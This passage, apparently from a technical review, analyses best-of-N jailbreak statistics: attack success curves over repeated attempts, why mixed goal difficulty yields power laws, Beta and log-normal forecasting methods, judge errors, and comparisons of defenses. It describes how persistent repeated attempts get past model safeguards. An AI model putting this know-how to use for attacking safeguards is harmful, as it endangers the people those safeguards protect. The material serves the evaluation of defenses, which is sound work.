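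Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own experiments. One of their attacks sent the same prompt 100 times for each goal, with the target model set to temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers could differ only through rounding effects on the server. Every answer was genuine and looked normal, so nobody could have spotted the fault by reading them. An audit of 95 stored sets of results found it in 6 of the 18 sets from one round of experiments and in matching sets from three earlier rounds. The researchers changed the temperature to 1 for all the attacks and reran the affected experiments and the rest of the 18-set round.

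Zhang and colleagues recommend a check that uses only stored answers. It divides the number of distinct answers for each goal by the number of attempts, $N$, then takes the median over the goals. If a typical goal has 100 attempts but only three distinct answers, the result is 0.03, and the figure reported as ASR@100 is closer to ASR@3. After the repair, they found values between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments.

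A low value is a reason to look more closely, but it can be harmless. Some defenses use a separate program to screen requests and send the same stock refusal whenever they block one, so a hundred different prompts can produce a hundred identical answers because the defense is working. A model that always refuses in nearly the same words also produces a low value.

A high value also doesn't guarantee a thorough search, because two answers that differ by one word count as distinct. Counting distinct prompts has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues varied prompts in two ways, each with a median of 100 distinct prompts per goal. The first method got at least one prompt past one screening program for 93 of 100 goals, and the second did so for 67. Against another program, the first method succeeded for 53 goals and the second for 86. The results depended on whether the variation changed something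 that the particular program was sensitive to, which a count of distinct strings cannot measure.

### Stopping single attempts and stopping a persistent attacker

Developers often describe a defense by the share of attempts it stops. Zhang and colleagues show how little that can reveal about repeated attempts. They tested two defenses on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each:

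| | Model checks the request itself | Separate program screens the request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts without a harmful answer | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Successful attempts out of 10,000 | 23 | 444 |
| Goals broken at least once out of 100 | 12 | 10 |

The first defense let through about one-twentieth as many harmful answers, yet the attacker achieved at least as many goals against it. The researchers acknowledge that the two-goal difference is too small to show which defense is better against a persistent attacker. In an earlier round, changing only the random seed moved the first defense's count on this model from 15 to 8. It is also unclear how severe the answers were, since only one of the 15 goals produced an answer with specific, usable detail. Still, the comparison shows that a twentyfold advantage on single attempts can disappear over 100 attempts.

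A third defense, which rewords each request several times and takes a majority vote, shows the same weakness more clearly. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33%, which would look like solid progress in a single-attempt test. But over 100 attempts, the number of broken goals fell only from 95 to 93. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people testing a defense report both the per-attempt success rate and the share of goals broken within a stated number of attempts.

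The number of goals broken in 100 attempts cannot be worked out from the average success rate per attempt. If every goal were equally likely to break, a rate of 0.23% per attempt would break about 21 of 100 goals in 100 attempts at each, and a rate of 4.44% would break about 99. The actual counts were 12 and 10. The first defense's 23 successes averaged about two per broken goal. The second defense had about 44 successes per broken goal and none for the other 90 goals.

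## Why the average curve is slow when each goal falls fast

The screening program's failures all fell on ten goals because some goals are much easier to break than others. This variation also explains the shape of attack success curves.

A single goal's chance of surviving $N$ attempts, $(1-p)^N$, declines exponentially because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor, but averages over whole test sets fall far more slowly. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 59% of goals survived 100 attempts and 22% survived 10,000.

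### Three goals of different difficulty

Take three goals with values of $p$ of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Their chances of surviving are:

| Attempts at each goal | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 0.1% | Average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

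Each goal falls within about a factor of ten of its own typical time, but the typical times differ, so the average falls slowly. By 100 attempts the easiest goal has almost certainly been broken and adds almost nothing to the average. By 1,000 attempts nearly all of the average comes from the hardest goal. The average $p$ of the three goals is 3.7%, and if every goal had that value, the average chance of surviving 100 attempts would be only 2% instead of 42%.

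The average declines slowly only while harder goals remain. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the chance that the last goal is still unbroken falls to almost zero, and so does the average. A fourth goal with $p$ = 0.01% would keep the average at about 9% after 10,000 attempts. For the average to decline slowly over many powers of ten, the test set needs some goals at every level of difficulty, in the right proportions.

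Statisticians use the word "mixture" for a population whose members have different probabilities. Software reliability models that give each fault its own rate use the same arithmetic.

### The explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues

Schaeffer and colleagues worked out what those proportions have to be. They had noticed the same pattern in two unrelated datasets, the jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues and mathematics data from Brown and colleagues, who had seven versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, make 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems. There, too, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The exponent $b$ rose steadily with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

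They then plotted a separate curve for each problem and each jailbreak goal and reported that all fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they computed the curves with the exact formula for stored attempts, which uses only the total numbers of successes and attempts. For a problem with more than a few successes, that formula produces a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in. For a jailbreak run that stopped at its first success, it produces a straight line. A better reason to expect each goal's curve to fall exponentially is that every attempt is a fresh random draw from the same process.

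Their main contribution is a mathematical condition on the goals that are hardest to break. Let $f(p)$ be the density of goals, which describes how thickly they are packed around each value of $p$. If, close to zero,

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

for some constant $C$, then at large $N$ the survivors, meaning the share of goals not yet broken, follow a power law:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

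Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole: for a whole number $n$, $\Gamma(n)$ is $(n-1)!$.

The proof is short in outline. Only goals with a very small $p$ survive many attempts, and for those $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$. The survivors are therefore approximately

$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-Np}\,dp$$

Substituting $u = Np$ moves every $N$ out of the integral as a factor of $N^{-b}$, and the remaining integral is the definition of $\Gamma(b)$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same substitution to show that any distribution of difficulties that follows a power law near zero gives a power law in the number of attempts.

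The share of goals with $p$ below some small value $x$ must be proportional to $x^b$. With $b$ = 0.3, about half as many goals lie below 0.1% as below 1%, and the number halves again below 0.01%. The goals still unachieved after $N$ attempts are mostly those with $p$ below roughly $1/N$. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that cutoff tenfold, but only about halves the number of unachieved goals.

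Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild assumptions a power law in the average requires this pattern near zero. One assumption is that no group of goals has a $p$ of exactly zero. If some goals were unbreakable, the curve would level off below 100%.

Several familiar distributions meet the condition. If $p$ is spread evenly from zero upward, the exponent is 1. But the number of survivors eventually falls exponentially if every goal has the same $p$, or if all values lie above some positive minimum, however small.

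### The model that broke the pattern

Llama 3 8B, the one model whose ASR rose too fast for a power law, gave Schaeffer and colleagues a natural test of their explanation. They explain that the attack broke every goal within the permitted 10,000 attempts, so there was no tail of very hard goals to slow the average. (Hughes and colleagues give a final success rate of 94% for a model they call Llama 3.1 8B. If this is the same model, the gap may come from answers that people later rejected.)

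The exception fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it is only one model and every finite test set must eventually behave this way. A list of 159 goals has a hardest goal, and once $N$ is well above $1/p$ for that goal, the expected number of surviving goals falls exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) suggests that the switch from a power law to exponential behavior that other researchers had reported at large budgets comes from the limited size of the test set, not from a change in how the model responds.

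The data also cannot show the far end of the tail. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35 of the 159 goals had no successful attack in 10,000 attempts. Most of them probably have a $p$ below about 0.01%, but the records cannot be used to distinguish a goal at 0.005% from one at 0.00001%. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained good fits with a curve that follows a power law near zero, while Biroli argues for a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard goals and an exponent that drifts.

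It is also unclear why difficulties are spread this way. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures: people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to data that show a neat pattern. If the first is right, the exponent reflects the list of goals as much as the model. A tester who drops the hardest goals will get a steeper curve from the same model.

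### Survivors when difficulty follows a Beta distribution

The condition near zero determines only the end of the curve. To calculate the whole of it, one needs a complete distribution for $p$. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$f(p) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}\,p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how many goals have $p$ near zero. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the density falls as $p$ approaches 1. The average $p$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

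To find the survivors, multiply the density by $(1-p)^N$ and integrate over all values of $p$. The multiplication only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+N-1$, so the result is another Beta integral, whose value is known. After $\Gamma(\alpha)$ cancels, this leaves

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

The formula can also be written as a product that needs no gamma functions:

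$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\times\frac{\beta+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{\beta+N-1}{\alpha+\beta+N-1}$$

Each factor is the chance that a goal that has survived so far also survives the next attempt. If all goals had the same $p$, every factor would be $1-p$. Here the factors rise toward 1, because each round of attempts removes mostly easy goals and leaves harder ones. Among goals that have survived $N$ attempts, the average $p$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+N)$.

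For large $N$, the ratio $\Gamma(\beta+N)/\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)$ approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $b$ of the fitted power law is therefore $\alpha$, and $\beta$ affects only the constant in front. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived this kind of law for repeated attempts at difficult tasks. It applies the Beta distribution to the chance of failure instead of success, which swaps the two parameters, so the exponent is called $\beta$.

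A larger $\alpha$ means faster growth in success. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 63% of the surviving goals unbroken when $\alpha$ is 0.2, 40% when it is 0.4 and 16% when it is 0.8. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and uses it to predict success at large budgets, but one remark in the paper wrongly describes risk as growing rapidly when $\alpha$ is small. By the paper's own formula, going from 80% to 95% success takes about 6 times as many attempts when $\alpha$ is 0.8, 32 times as many when it is 0.4 and about 1,000 times as many when it is 0.2.

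How fast an attack's success rate grows with more attempts depends on the tail, so a single-attempt test can rank two attacks wrongly. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini, randomly altering the prompt worked less often on one attempt than adding text written by a specially trained model, but it was ahead by 15 attempts.

### A worked example with 159 goals

Feng and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 0.4 and $\beta$ = 4 in a simulated test with 159 goals, the number Hughes and colleagues used in their experiment. These values make a convenient example because the resulting curve is only slightly higher than those measured for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus.

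The average $p$ is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but few goals are near the average. About 30% of goals have a $p$ above 10%, and 40% lie between 1% and 10%. Another 18% lie between 0.1% and 1%, and the remaining 12%, or 19 goals, are below 0.1%. The exact formula gives:

| Attempts per goal | ASR | Goals broken | Goals unbroken | Average $p$ of unbroken goals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 14 | 145 | 7.4% |
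| 10 | 41% | 65 | 94 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | 117 | 42 | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 142 | 17 | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 152 | 7 | 0.0040% |

These are expected values. In a real test with 100 attempts per goal, the number of broken goals would typically be five or six higher or lower by chance.

The last column shows why progress slows. The first attempt at each of the 159 goals breaks about 14 of them. After 1,000 attempts per goal, 17 goals remain, and one more attempt at each would break less than a hundredth of a goal on average. The mixture leaves 42 goals unbroken after 100 attempts each, whereas an attacker would almost certainly have broken all 159 by then if every goal had a $p$ of 9.1%.

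The hardest goals barely change the attack success rate (ASR) at one attempt, but they account for most of the goals still unbroken after 1,000. If the tester had left out the 19 goals with a success rate below 0.1% per attempt, ASR at one attempt would be 10% instead of 9%. After 100 attempts, 17% of the goals on the shorter list would still be unbroken, compared with 26% on the full list. After 1,000 attempts, 1.4% would be unbroken instead of 11%, and after 10,000, practically none instead of 4%. Removing one goal in eight would turn the power law into exponential decline, much as happened with Llama 3 8B.

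In this example, the simple power law for survivors is $1.69\,N^{-0.4}$, and it works well only from about 100 attempts onward. At 100 attempts it gives an ASR of 73.2%, close to the exact value of 73.6%. At 10 attempts it gives 33% instead of 41%, and at one attempt it gives an impossible 169% survivors.

The curves of Hughes and colleagues looked straight even at budgets where most goals were unbroken. This may be because they used the negative logarithm of ASR. Over successive tenfold increases in attempts, survivors in the example fall by factors of 1.5, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.5, which is not a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The negative logarithm of ASR falls by factors of 2.7, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6, which is nearly straight from the first attempt. A line through its first and last points would have a slope of about 0.44, slightly steeper than the true exponent of 0.4.

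The Beta distribution is convenient but may not match a real test set. It allows some goals to have a $p$ close to 1, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found that in most of their data the highest single-attempt success rates were nearer 1% or 10%. They had to add a ceiling to their distributions to get good fits. A ceiling changes the early part of the curve and the constant, but not the exponent.

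### Differences between wordings of the same goal

For a single goal, some altered prompts work much better than others. Biroli points out that this variation, unlike variation between goals, does not slow the curve if the attacker draws a new alteration for every attempt. In that case, ASR@$N$ depends on the alterations only through their average success rate, $p$.

The variation does matter when the attacker picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times. On a goal with $p$ = 1%, the chance of success is still 63% if every wording works 1% of the time. But it is only 1% if one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, because the attacker has probably picked one that never works.

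An attack that draws a few wordings and repeats each one has a different curve from an attack that changes the wording every time, even if both make the same total number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues' attack changed the prompt at every attempt, so its slow average has to come from differences between goals.

### Whether the same goals stay hard

The mixture explanation requires that some goals are hard and stay hard. A slow average could have other causes. For example, a service might become stricter as attempts accumulate, which would lower $p$ during the attack. Running the attack again can test whether the same goals stay hard. If all goals were equally hard and the order in which they broke were due only to chance, the order in a second run would be unrelated to the order in the first.

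Hughes and colleagues ranked the goals by the number of attempts each took to break, with unbroken goals tied for last place. They calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely the order of the goals in one run matches the order in another. The correlations between runs on GPT-4o mini that differed only in the random seed were 0.78 and 0.86, which are too high to be due to luck alone.

The correlations between runs could hardly be much higher, because the number of attempts before a first success is a noisy measure of difficulty. For a goal with $p$ = 1%, half of all runs get their first success between about the 29th and the 138th attempt, a quarter get it sooner, and a quarter later. In the example with 159 goals, this noise would limit the correlation between two runs to roughly 0.8, even if every goal's $p$ stayed the same.

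The rank correlations between different models were typically 0.6 to 0.8, not far below those for repeated runs on one model. Goals that are hard on one model therefore tend to be hard on others, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that some requests are inherently harder to jailbreak. Correlations between text, image and audio attacks were weaker but still moderate.

The order in which goals fall carries over between models better than the number of attempts each goal takes. Correlations were generally lower for the logarithms of the attempts needed than for the ranks, and the attempts needed for a single goal often varied by several powers of ten from run to run. A tester can use results from one model to guess which goals will break last on another, but not how many attempts they will take. Within each run, the numbers of attempts were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with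 no separate easy and hard groups, and a slow average requires this kind of gradual spread.

The clearest exception was a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breaking, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Its correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. Nearly half of the goals were never broken on this model and so tied for last place, which makes its ranking less informative. But about as many goals survived on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers don't single that model out as different. They take the low correlations as a sign that circuit breaking works differently from ordinary safety training. If so, testers who use an ordinary model to choose hard goals may choose the wrong ones for a model with this defense.

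## Predicting success at larger budgets

A tester who can run only 100 attempts per goal may want to know how often an attacker would succeed with 10,000. To extend the curve that far, the tester must make an assumption about the goals that no attempt has yet achieved, and forecasting methods differ mainly in that assumption.

### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed the measured ASR by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts to 7,200 attempts missed by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were good for models with a low final ASR but consistently too low for models with a high one, so a developer who relied on them would have thought those models safer than they were.

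The low budgets used to fit the line may explain part of the error. The researchers spaced their budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale and dropped only the first five, so more than half of the fitted range was below 100 attempts, where a power law may not hold yet. A line through only the published figures at 100 and 1,000 attempts comes within 1.3 percentage points of the measured ASR at 10,000 for all six Claude, GPT and Gemini models. For GPT-4o, it gives 88.3%, compared with a measured 88.7%. This is not a fair forecast, because the researchers probably used the complete runs to smooth the published figures.

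Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, make this objection to straight-line fits in general. They add that the points on the curve all come from the same attempts and vary in precision, while ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally precise. They also show how a line that fits well can lead in the wrong direction. Suppose the survivors follow

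$$0.9\,N^{-0.5}+0.1\,N^{-0.1}$$

The first term dominates at small budgets and the second at large ones. Extending a line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts gives 2.7% survivors at 10,000, but the true figure is 4.9%. The line overestimates attack success, which is the opposite of the error Hughes and colleagues found.

Kazdan and colleagues report that straight-line regression forecast poorly in their tests. However, their printed formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, while Hughes and colleagues used the logarithm of the negative logarithm of that rate. If Kazdan and colleagues ran the formula as printed, their result is little evidence for or against the method Hughes and colleagues used.

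### Fitting the spread of difficulty

An alternative is to estimate how difficulty varies between goals and calculate the curve from that. Feng and colleagues do this with SABER, which assumes that the per-attempt success probabilities follow a Beta distribution.

First, the tester makes $n$ attempts at every goal and counts the successes, $k$, for each. The next step is to find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the whole set of counts most likely. For one goal, the chance of $k$ successes is

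$$\Pr(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(\alpha+k,\;\beta+n-k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(x,y)=\Gamma(x)\Gamma(y)/\Gamma(x+y)$. This is the Beta-binomial distribution. It averages the ordinary chance of $k$ successes over every value that $p$ might have. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts therefore counts as one whose $p$ could be 0.5% or 0.0001%, whereas the plug-in estimate would set it to zero.

The last step extends the curve from the measured point at $n$ attempts:

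$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimate. It follows from the power law for survivors, but the unknown constant in front and $\beta$ both cancel. In the earlier example with 159 goals, $\alpha$ was 0.4 and 26.4% of goals survived 100 attempts. Increasing the budget to 1,000 attempts multiplies that fraction by $0.1^{0.4}$, or 0.40, which leaves 10.5% and gives an ASR of 89.5%. The exact value is 89.4%.

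To test the method, the researchers combined three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals, drew 100 attempts per goal at random, and forecast ASR@1,000 from those. The anchored estimate had a mean error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the plug-in estimate, which is a weak baseline because it is strongly biased downward. The anchored estimate also did better, by a smaller margin, than a straight line fitted to the same small sample.

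Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate but do not explain it. The largest error was 6 points, for random text alterations on GPT-4.1 mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured ASR was 88.6%.

They also derive a confidence interval for the forecast from the uncertainty in $\alpha$. This interval is probably too narrow because it assumes that the measured ASR@$n$ is exact and that the Beta distribution is correct.

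The same formula can also estimate the budget an attacker would need to reach a target ASR, but these estimates are much more sensitive to errors in $\alpha$. In the example with 159 goals, extrapolating from the measured ASR at 100 attempts gives a budget for 95% of about 26,000 attempts if $\alpha$ is 0.3, 6,400 if it is 0.4, and 2,800 if it is 0.5. Feng and colleagues report three forecasts of the budget for 95% that missed by 4%, 12% and 19%, but these extrapolated from 200 attempts to at most 484.

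### Where to spend the attempts

A tester with a fixed total has to choose between more goals and more attempts at each. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in all, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of $\alpha$ from 1,000 goals with ten attempts each. On real data the choice mattered less. With about 8,000 attempts, the mean error was 2.3 points for 40 goals and 2.2 for 159. (The paper prints these totals ten times too large.)

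Kazdan and colleagues recommend spending most attempts on the goals that look hardest. Learning whether $p$ is 25% or 75% is useless for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, because either goal will almost certainly break. For a simple estimator, they show that the best number of attempts at a goal is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2N-1}}$$

This is largest when $p=1/(2N)$, so a tester forecasting 1,000 attempts should concentrate on goals with $p$ near 0.05%. The tester does not know $p$ in advance, so their program keeps choosing the goal that looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts. A Beta-binomial fit can handle the resulting unequal numbers of attempts.

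When forecasts from 10,000 attempts in total were checked against 10,000 real attempts at every problem, the new Beta-binomial method was at least as accurate as the older methods throughout. The benefit of allocating attempts unevenly was hard to separate from that of the better fit, except in simulations, where uneven allocation helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones.

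### Two attacks that change places

A forecast is most useful when it changes a decision, such as which attack to test with. On GPT-4.1 mini, the random text alterations tested by Feng and colleagues had overtaken ADV-LLM, the specially trained model, in success rate by the 15th attempt.

The fitted distribution for ADV-LLM has $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\beta = 0.44$, which gives an average $p$ of 27%, while the one for random alterations has $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 2.14$, which gives an average of 15%. ADV-LLM works very well on some goals and hardly ever on others, so extra attempts raise its ASR only a little. The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the measured ASR was 93% for random alterations and 75% for ADV-LLM, which has the smaller $\alpha$ and gained more slowly.

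### Why percentage points can mislead

When ASR is close to 100%, no forecast of a high ASR can miss by many points. Half of the twelve measured rates in the test by Feng and colleagues were above 97%. The error looks different when it is calculated for the survivors:

| ASR@1,000, measured | ASR@1,000, forecast | Error in points | Survivors, measured | Survivors, forecast | Forecast survivors ÷ measured |
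|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 88.59% | 82.54% | 6.05 | 11.41% | 17.46% | 1.5 |
| 98.66% | 96.37% | 2.29 | 1.34% | 3.63% | 2.7 |
| 99.97% | 99.71% | 0.26 | 0.03% | 0.29% | about 10 |

The forecast with the smallest error in points has the largest relative error in survivors.

On a list of 159 goals, the gap between forecast and measurement in the last row makes no practical difference, since both figures come to less than one goal. It would matter if the list represented a much larger set of harmful requests. Out of 10,000, about 3 would survive according to the measurement and 29 according to the forecast. The gap also affects budget estimates. The fitted $\alpha$ in that case was 0.99, so the number of survivors is almost inversely proportional to the number of attempts, and a tenfold error in survivors becomes roughly a tenfold error in the budget needed to reach a given survival rate.

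When the ASR is low, a forecast error is proportionally larger for successes than for survivors. If the true ASR is 10%, a forecast of 12% underestimates the survivors by about 2% but overestimates the successes by 20%. Testers can choose the measure that suits their question, but they should not directly compare one method's error on survivors with another's error on ASR.

### A distribution with fewer extremely hard goals

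Biroli measures forecasts by their relative error in survivors, and on that measure the Beta distribution does less well. The paper replaces it with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve. If $h=-\ln p$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the survivors after $N$ attempts are approximately the average of

$$\exp\left(-N e^{-h}\right)$$

over that bell curve. The lower tail of a log-normal distribution thins out faster than any power of $p$, so there are fewer extremely hard goals than under a Beta distribution, and success at large budgets grows faster.

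The difference appears in the local exponent, the slope of the survivors' curve on a log-log plot. The exponent is constant under a power law but keeps rising slowly with more attempts under a log-normal distribution. It also rises under a Beta distribution before settling at $\alpha$, so ruling out the Beta distribution requires evidence from large budgets.

Biroli's experiments covered five open models, but only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were tested on the full 400 goals with 10,000 attempts per goal. The other three were tested on 100 goals with far fewer attempts. Most of the attacks added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which requires access to the model's files. A smaller experiment with altered characters gave a similar pattern.

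On the 3B model, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Part of this rise is suspect, because by about 111 attempts the hardest goal had begun to determine the curve. The 7B model gives cleaner evidence. With the stricter of two judges, its exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000. The log-normal fit gave 0.13 and 0.63 at the same two points. A line of the kind Hughes and colleagues used, fitted to the first 100 attempts, never gave an exponent above 0.28.

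The next table shows the typical factor by which each method's forecast of survivors was off, for budgets between 100 and 10,000. A factor of 1 would be a perfect forecast.

| Model | Judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3B | Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.6 | about 20 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench classifier | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3B | Both must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
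| Qwen 7B | Granite Guardian | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B | HarmBench classifier | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | Both must agree | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The log-normal forecasts were the best in every row. They also did well when Biroli fitted the distribution to a random half of the goals and forecast the other half. With the two stricter sets of verdicts, the log-normal forecasts typically missed by 5% to 16%, and the Beta forecasts by 27% to 61%.

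The comparison is less useful as a guide to saving money. Biroli describes the forecast as going from 100 altered prompts to 10,000, but the log-normal fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 prompts, or 30,000 answers per goal, three times as many as in the attack it forecast. The experiment shows that the log-normal shape suits these two models, but not how well a tester could estimate that shape from the 100 answers per goal that Feng and colleagues started with.

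### How far the level depends on the judge

The distribution had much the same shape under every judge, but its level differed. On the 3B model, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of answers as harmful and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. The fitted typical $p$ was 4.6% with Granite Guardian, 0.15% with the HarmBench classifier, and 0.05% when both had to agree, so how answers were judged alone changed the apparent difficulty about ninetyfold.

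Biroli then labeled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for answers that both flagged. Nearly all the "successes" on the 20 hardest goals were Granite Guardian's mistakes, as just 2 of 97 answers that it alone flagged were harmful.

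The audit also found harm in 3 of 96 answers that neither judge had flagged. Three answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but unflagged answers outnumbered flagged ones by 21 to 1. If 3% of them were harmful, the two judges together missed several times as many harmful answers as they caught. The human labeler counted even partial or degraded harmful content, which may account for some of the gap. A forecast from these data therefore predicts what a particular judge will flag.

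### Why the curve sometimes steepens

Some measured curves follow a power law for a while and then drop much faster. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, treat this as a real change in how the model responds to a strong attack. They find that without an attack, or with a weak one, survivors fall as a power of $N$. When they add text designed to break down the refusal, the survivors can follow

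$$C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are constants fitted to the curve. The exponential factor takes over once $N$ is larger than about $1/\mu$.

The constant $\mu$ is above zero only if every goal's $p$ is at least some positive minimum. If that minimum is 1%, for instance, no goal has more than a 0.7% chance of remaining unachieved after 500 attempts. If there is no such minimum, the power law remains.

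Halder and colleagues borrow a model from the physics of spin glasses, disordered magnets with many competing stable states, to explain where a minimum might come from. Here an answer is a string of binary values, and random weights set by the prompt make some strings more likely than others. The likely strings form clusters, some of which they label unsafe, and an attack adds a bias toward the unsafe clusters. Some prompts remain almost perfectly safe when the bias is weak, but a strong bias gives even the safest prompt a definite chance of an unsafe answer.

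The paper reports the steepening on Llama 3.2 3B, while attack success on a commercial GPT model stayed close to a power law. The paper's explanation is that whether the steepening occurs depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

Biroli argues that a finite test set is enough to produce the same curve, because its hardest goal eventually determines the average. Biroli checked this by recalculating the curve for random subsets of the 400 goals. The curves for larger subsets began to steepen at larger budgets, as expected if the argument is right. If all goals shared a true minimum, the curves would begin to steepen at about the same budget regardless of the number of goals.

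This is good evidence for Biroli's own data, but it does not settle the question for the two attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that optimize their text step by step, which includes both of these. Running them on test sets of different sizes would test the question directly.

A judge's mistakes can also produce a minimum $p$. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers to every goal, each goal has an apparent $p$ of at least 0.3%, and the curve will steepen after a few hundred attempts even if some goals are unbreakable. The audit suggests that something like this happened on the 3B model with Granite Guardian, since false verdicts dominated on the goals that determined the end of the curve. Halder and colleagues also used a language model, Mistral 7B, as their judge, so their curves need the same check.

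For a tester who cares only about a fixed list of goals, the steepening on that list is real if the successes are real. It becomes misleading when the tester treats the list as a sample of everything an attacker might request.

### Many different queries, each sent once

A developer may instead need to know whether any of the next 100,000 queries will produce a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a test of 100 to 1,000 queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

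Their method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare values. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest scores. For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to them and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one-in-a-million probability $p$ of producing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

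Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers usually measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling. This let them measure very small probabilities with little compute, but it left out responses that give the same information in other words.

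When they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the result was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to $-\ln p$ for all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method. (This does not contradict Biroli, who applies a log-normal distribution to $p$ itself and needs it to describe the hardest goals, not the easiest queries.)

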